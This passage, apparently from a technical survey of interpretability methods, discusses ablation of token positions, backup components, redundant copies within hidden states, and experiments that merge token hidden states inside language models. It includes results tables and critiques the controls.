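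The film review has 105 pairs of positions and 32,767 possible groups, too many to test routinely for every text. Researchers can use the sweep to choose which groups to test, such as all the commas, all the opinion words, or everything except the last token. The groups also have to account for backups, which start to matter only when the main cause is missing. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) distinguishes these backups from copies that act at the same time.

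*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for backup attention heads by removing a main set of heads and ranking the others by how much their own ablation effect grows. The same method could work for positions, by ablating the commas and then retesting every other position. If ablating "superb" makes little difference in the intact model but a large one after the commas are ablated, the model can use the word itself as a backup.

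Later layers can compensate for an ablation too. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) disrupted two neurons at the core of a verdict in Gemma-2-9b-it. Four later neurons contributed more to the verdict when both core neurons were disrupted than when only one was. One of the four had pushed strongly against the verdict in the intact model. So even joint ablation can understate how much the model normally relies on the ablated components.

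The layer at which ablation starts also affects the result. Ablating a comma's activations only after layer 10 will have little effect if the model copied the information stored there to other positions in layer 6. Running the test from several starting layers shows at which layer the position stops mattering. The replacement value is another choice to report. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists it and the token positions among six ways in which ablation studies differ.

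### Copies within one vector

A single hidden state can contain copies as well. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, gives the example $h = (y, y)$. If a probe uses only the first entry, removing its direction leaves $(0, y)$. The old probe then fails, but a new probe can recover $y$ exactly from the second entry. Because the information is still there after the ablation, the size of any drop in the model's performance doesn't show whether the model needed it.

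Jiang studied small models trained on formal tasks, such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested. After one probe direction was removed, a new probe recovered the original accuracy in every case checked. Jiang then removed probe directions one after another until no linear probe beat chance or the budget ran out. On two tasks that required tracking a running state, removing one direction had reduced the models' performance by between 0% and 4.9%. Removing the larger set eliminated between 78% and 98% of their above-chance accuracy in nine of ten cases, while removing random sets of the same size eliminated at most 3.9%.

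The random sets are necessary because removing many directions can damage a model whatever they encode. In a transformer trained on the bracket task, removing 100 random directions out of 128 reduced above-chance accuracy by 59%. The comparison was much clearer at 32 directions, where removing probe directions reduced it by 83% and removing random ones reduced it by 4%. A test on commas needs to remove random directions at the same commas, and ideally also ablate an equal number of ordinary tokens.

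The place where a probe works best can differ from the place where ablation does the most damage. In Pythia-160M, Jiang's bracket probe did best at layer 11, but ablating its direction did the most damage at layer 7. Jiang compared layers, but the same could be true of positions, so researchers shouldn't ablate only the position with the highest probe accuracy.

### Merging tokens inside the model

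Constituent-aware pooling tests whether a model still needs separate hidden states for the parts of a word or phrase. *Where Do LLMs Compose Meaning?* (Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas, 2026) merges these states at a chosen layer and runs the rest of the model on the shorter sequence. For example, if "mammal" consists of the tokens "m", "amm" and "al", one vector replaces their three hidden states. The merged vector can be the mean, sum or maximum of the originals, or the last of them. A second version merges the states within each phrase identified by a parser.

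They tested decoder-only models with 124 million to 8 billion parameters on naming a word from its definition, finding a synonym and finding a more general term. They used only questions that the model had answered correctly before merging. The table shows how many of those questions the models got wrong on the definition task after word pieces were merged without any fine-tuning. Depth is the share of layers before the merge.

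| Model | 1% depth: mean | 1% depth: last | 25% depth: mean | 25% depth: last | 75% depth: mean | 75% depth: last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-large | 9.2% | 23.1% | 4.9% | 19.4% | 2.6% | 6.3% |
| Gemma-2B | 23.5% | 98.5% | 16.2% | 88.5% | 31.0% | 62.7% |
| Qwen-3B | 12.3% | 14.9% | 8.6% | 17.9% | 4.0% | 5.3% |
| Llama3-8B | 25.0% | 100.0% | 5.9% | 94.6% | 3.4% | 60.4% |

Aljaafari and colleagues conclude that composition is spread over many layers rather than building steadily from one to the next, that models often still process tokens separately well into the middle layers, and that researchers rely too much on the last token as a summary. Most of the table is consistent with delayed merging, since early merges usually do more harm. The near-total losses in Llama and Gemma are harder to interpret. The mean and the last token are the same for a single-token word, so the difference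 between them must come from groups of several tokens. Qwen had no such collapse, so some technical sensitivity in the other two models is a plausible cause.

The researchers also ran controls on fine-tuned models. One grouped tokens at random, one restored the merged vectors to their original length, and one repeated each merged vector so that the sequence kept its original number of positions. These are the accuracies, averaged over the four ways of merging:

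| Version | Gemma-2B: 25% | Gemma-2B: 75% | Llama3-3B: 25% | Llama3-3B: 75% | GPT-2-large: 25% | GPT-2-large: 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word pieces merged | 67.4% | 80.5% | 68.9% | 85.1% | 92.3% | 96.7% |
| Vector length restored | 58.5% | 80.0% | 67.1% | 82.9% | 95.0% | 96.6% |
| Random groups | 23.8% | 48.0% | 39.0% | 77.1% | 37.0% | 77.9% |
| Merged vectors repeated | 21.2% | 32.0% | 3.0% | 5.4% | 9.7% | 6.2% |

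Merging random groups of tokens lowers accuracy more than merging the tokens within words, so it matters which tokens are merged. Aljaafari and colleagues take this to confirm that the losses reflect linguistic structure and not the strangeness of the altered hidden states. The last row casts doubt on this, because accuracy fell by a further 46 to 91 points when merged vectors were repeated, even though repeating them removes no information that the shorter sequence had. The models evidently perform badly on unusual inputs, and this may also explain some of the loss from ordinary merging.

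Small losses from late merges are also ambiguous. By then, the model may have combined the pieces of each word, or the final position may have already collected information from them and stopped using them. The study is therefore stronger evidence for composition spread over layers than for any claim about which positions hold the result.

It also merged words and phrases, whereas the sentiment of the film review depends on whole clauses. A closer test would merge the four hidden states of "The acting was superb" at successive layers and check whether the model still completes "Overall, the review is" the same way. If merging no longer changed the completion at some layer, ablating the comma as well would help show whether the sentiment information had moved to the comma.
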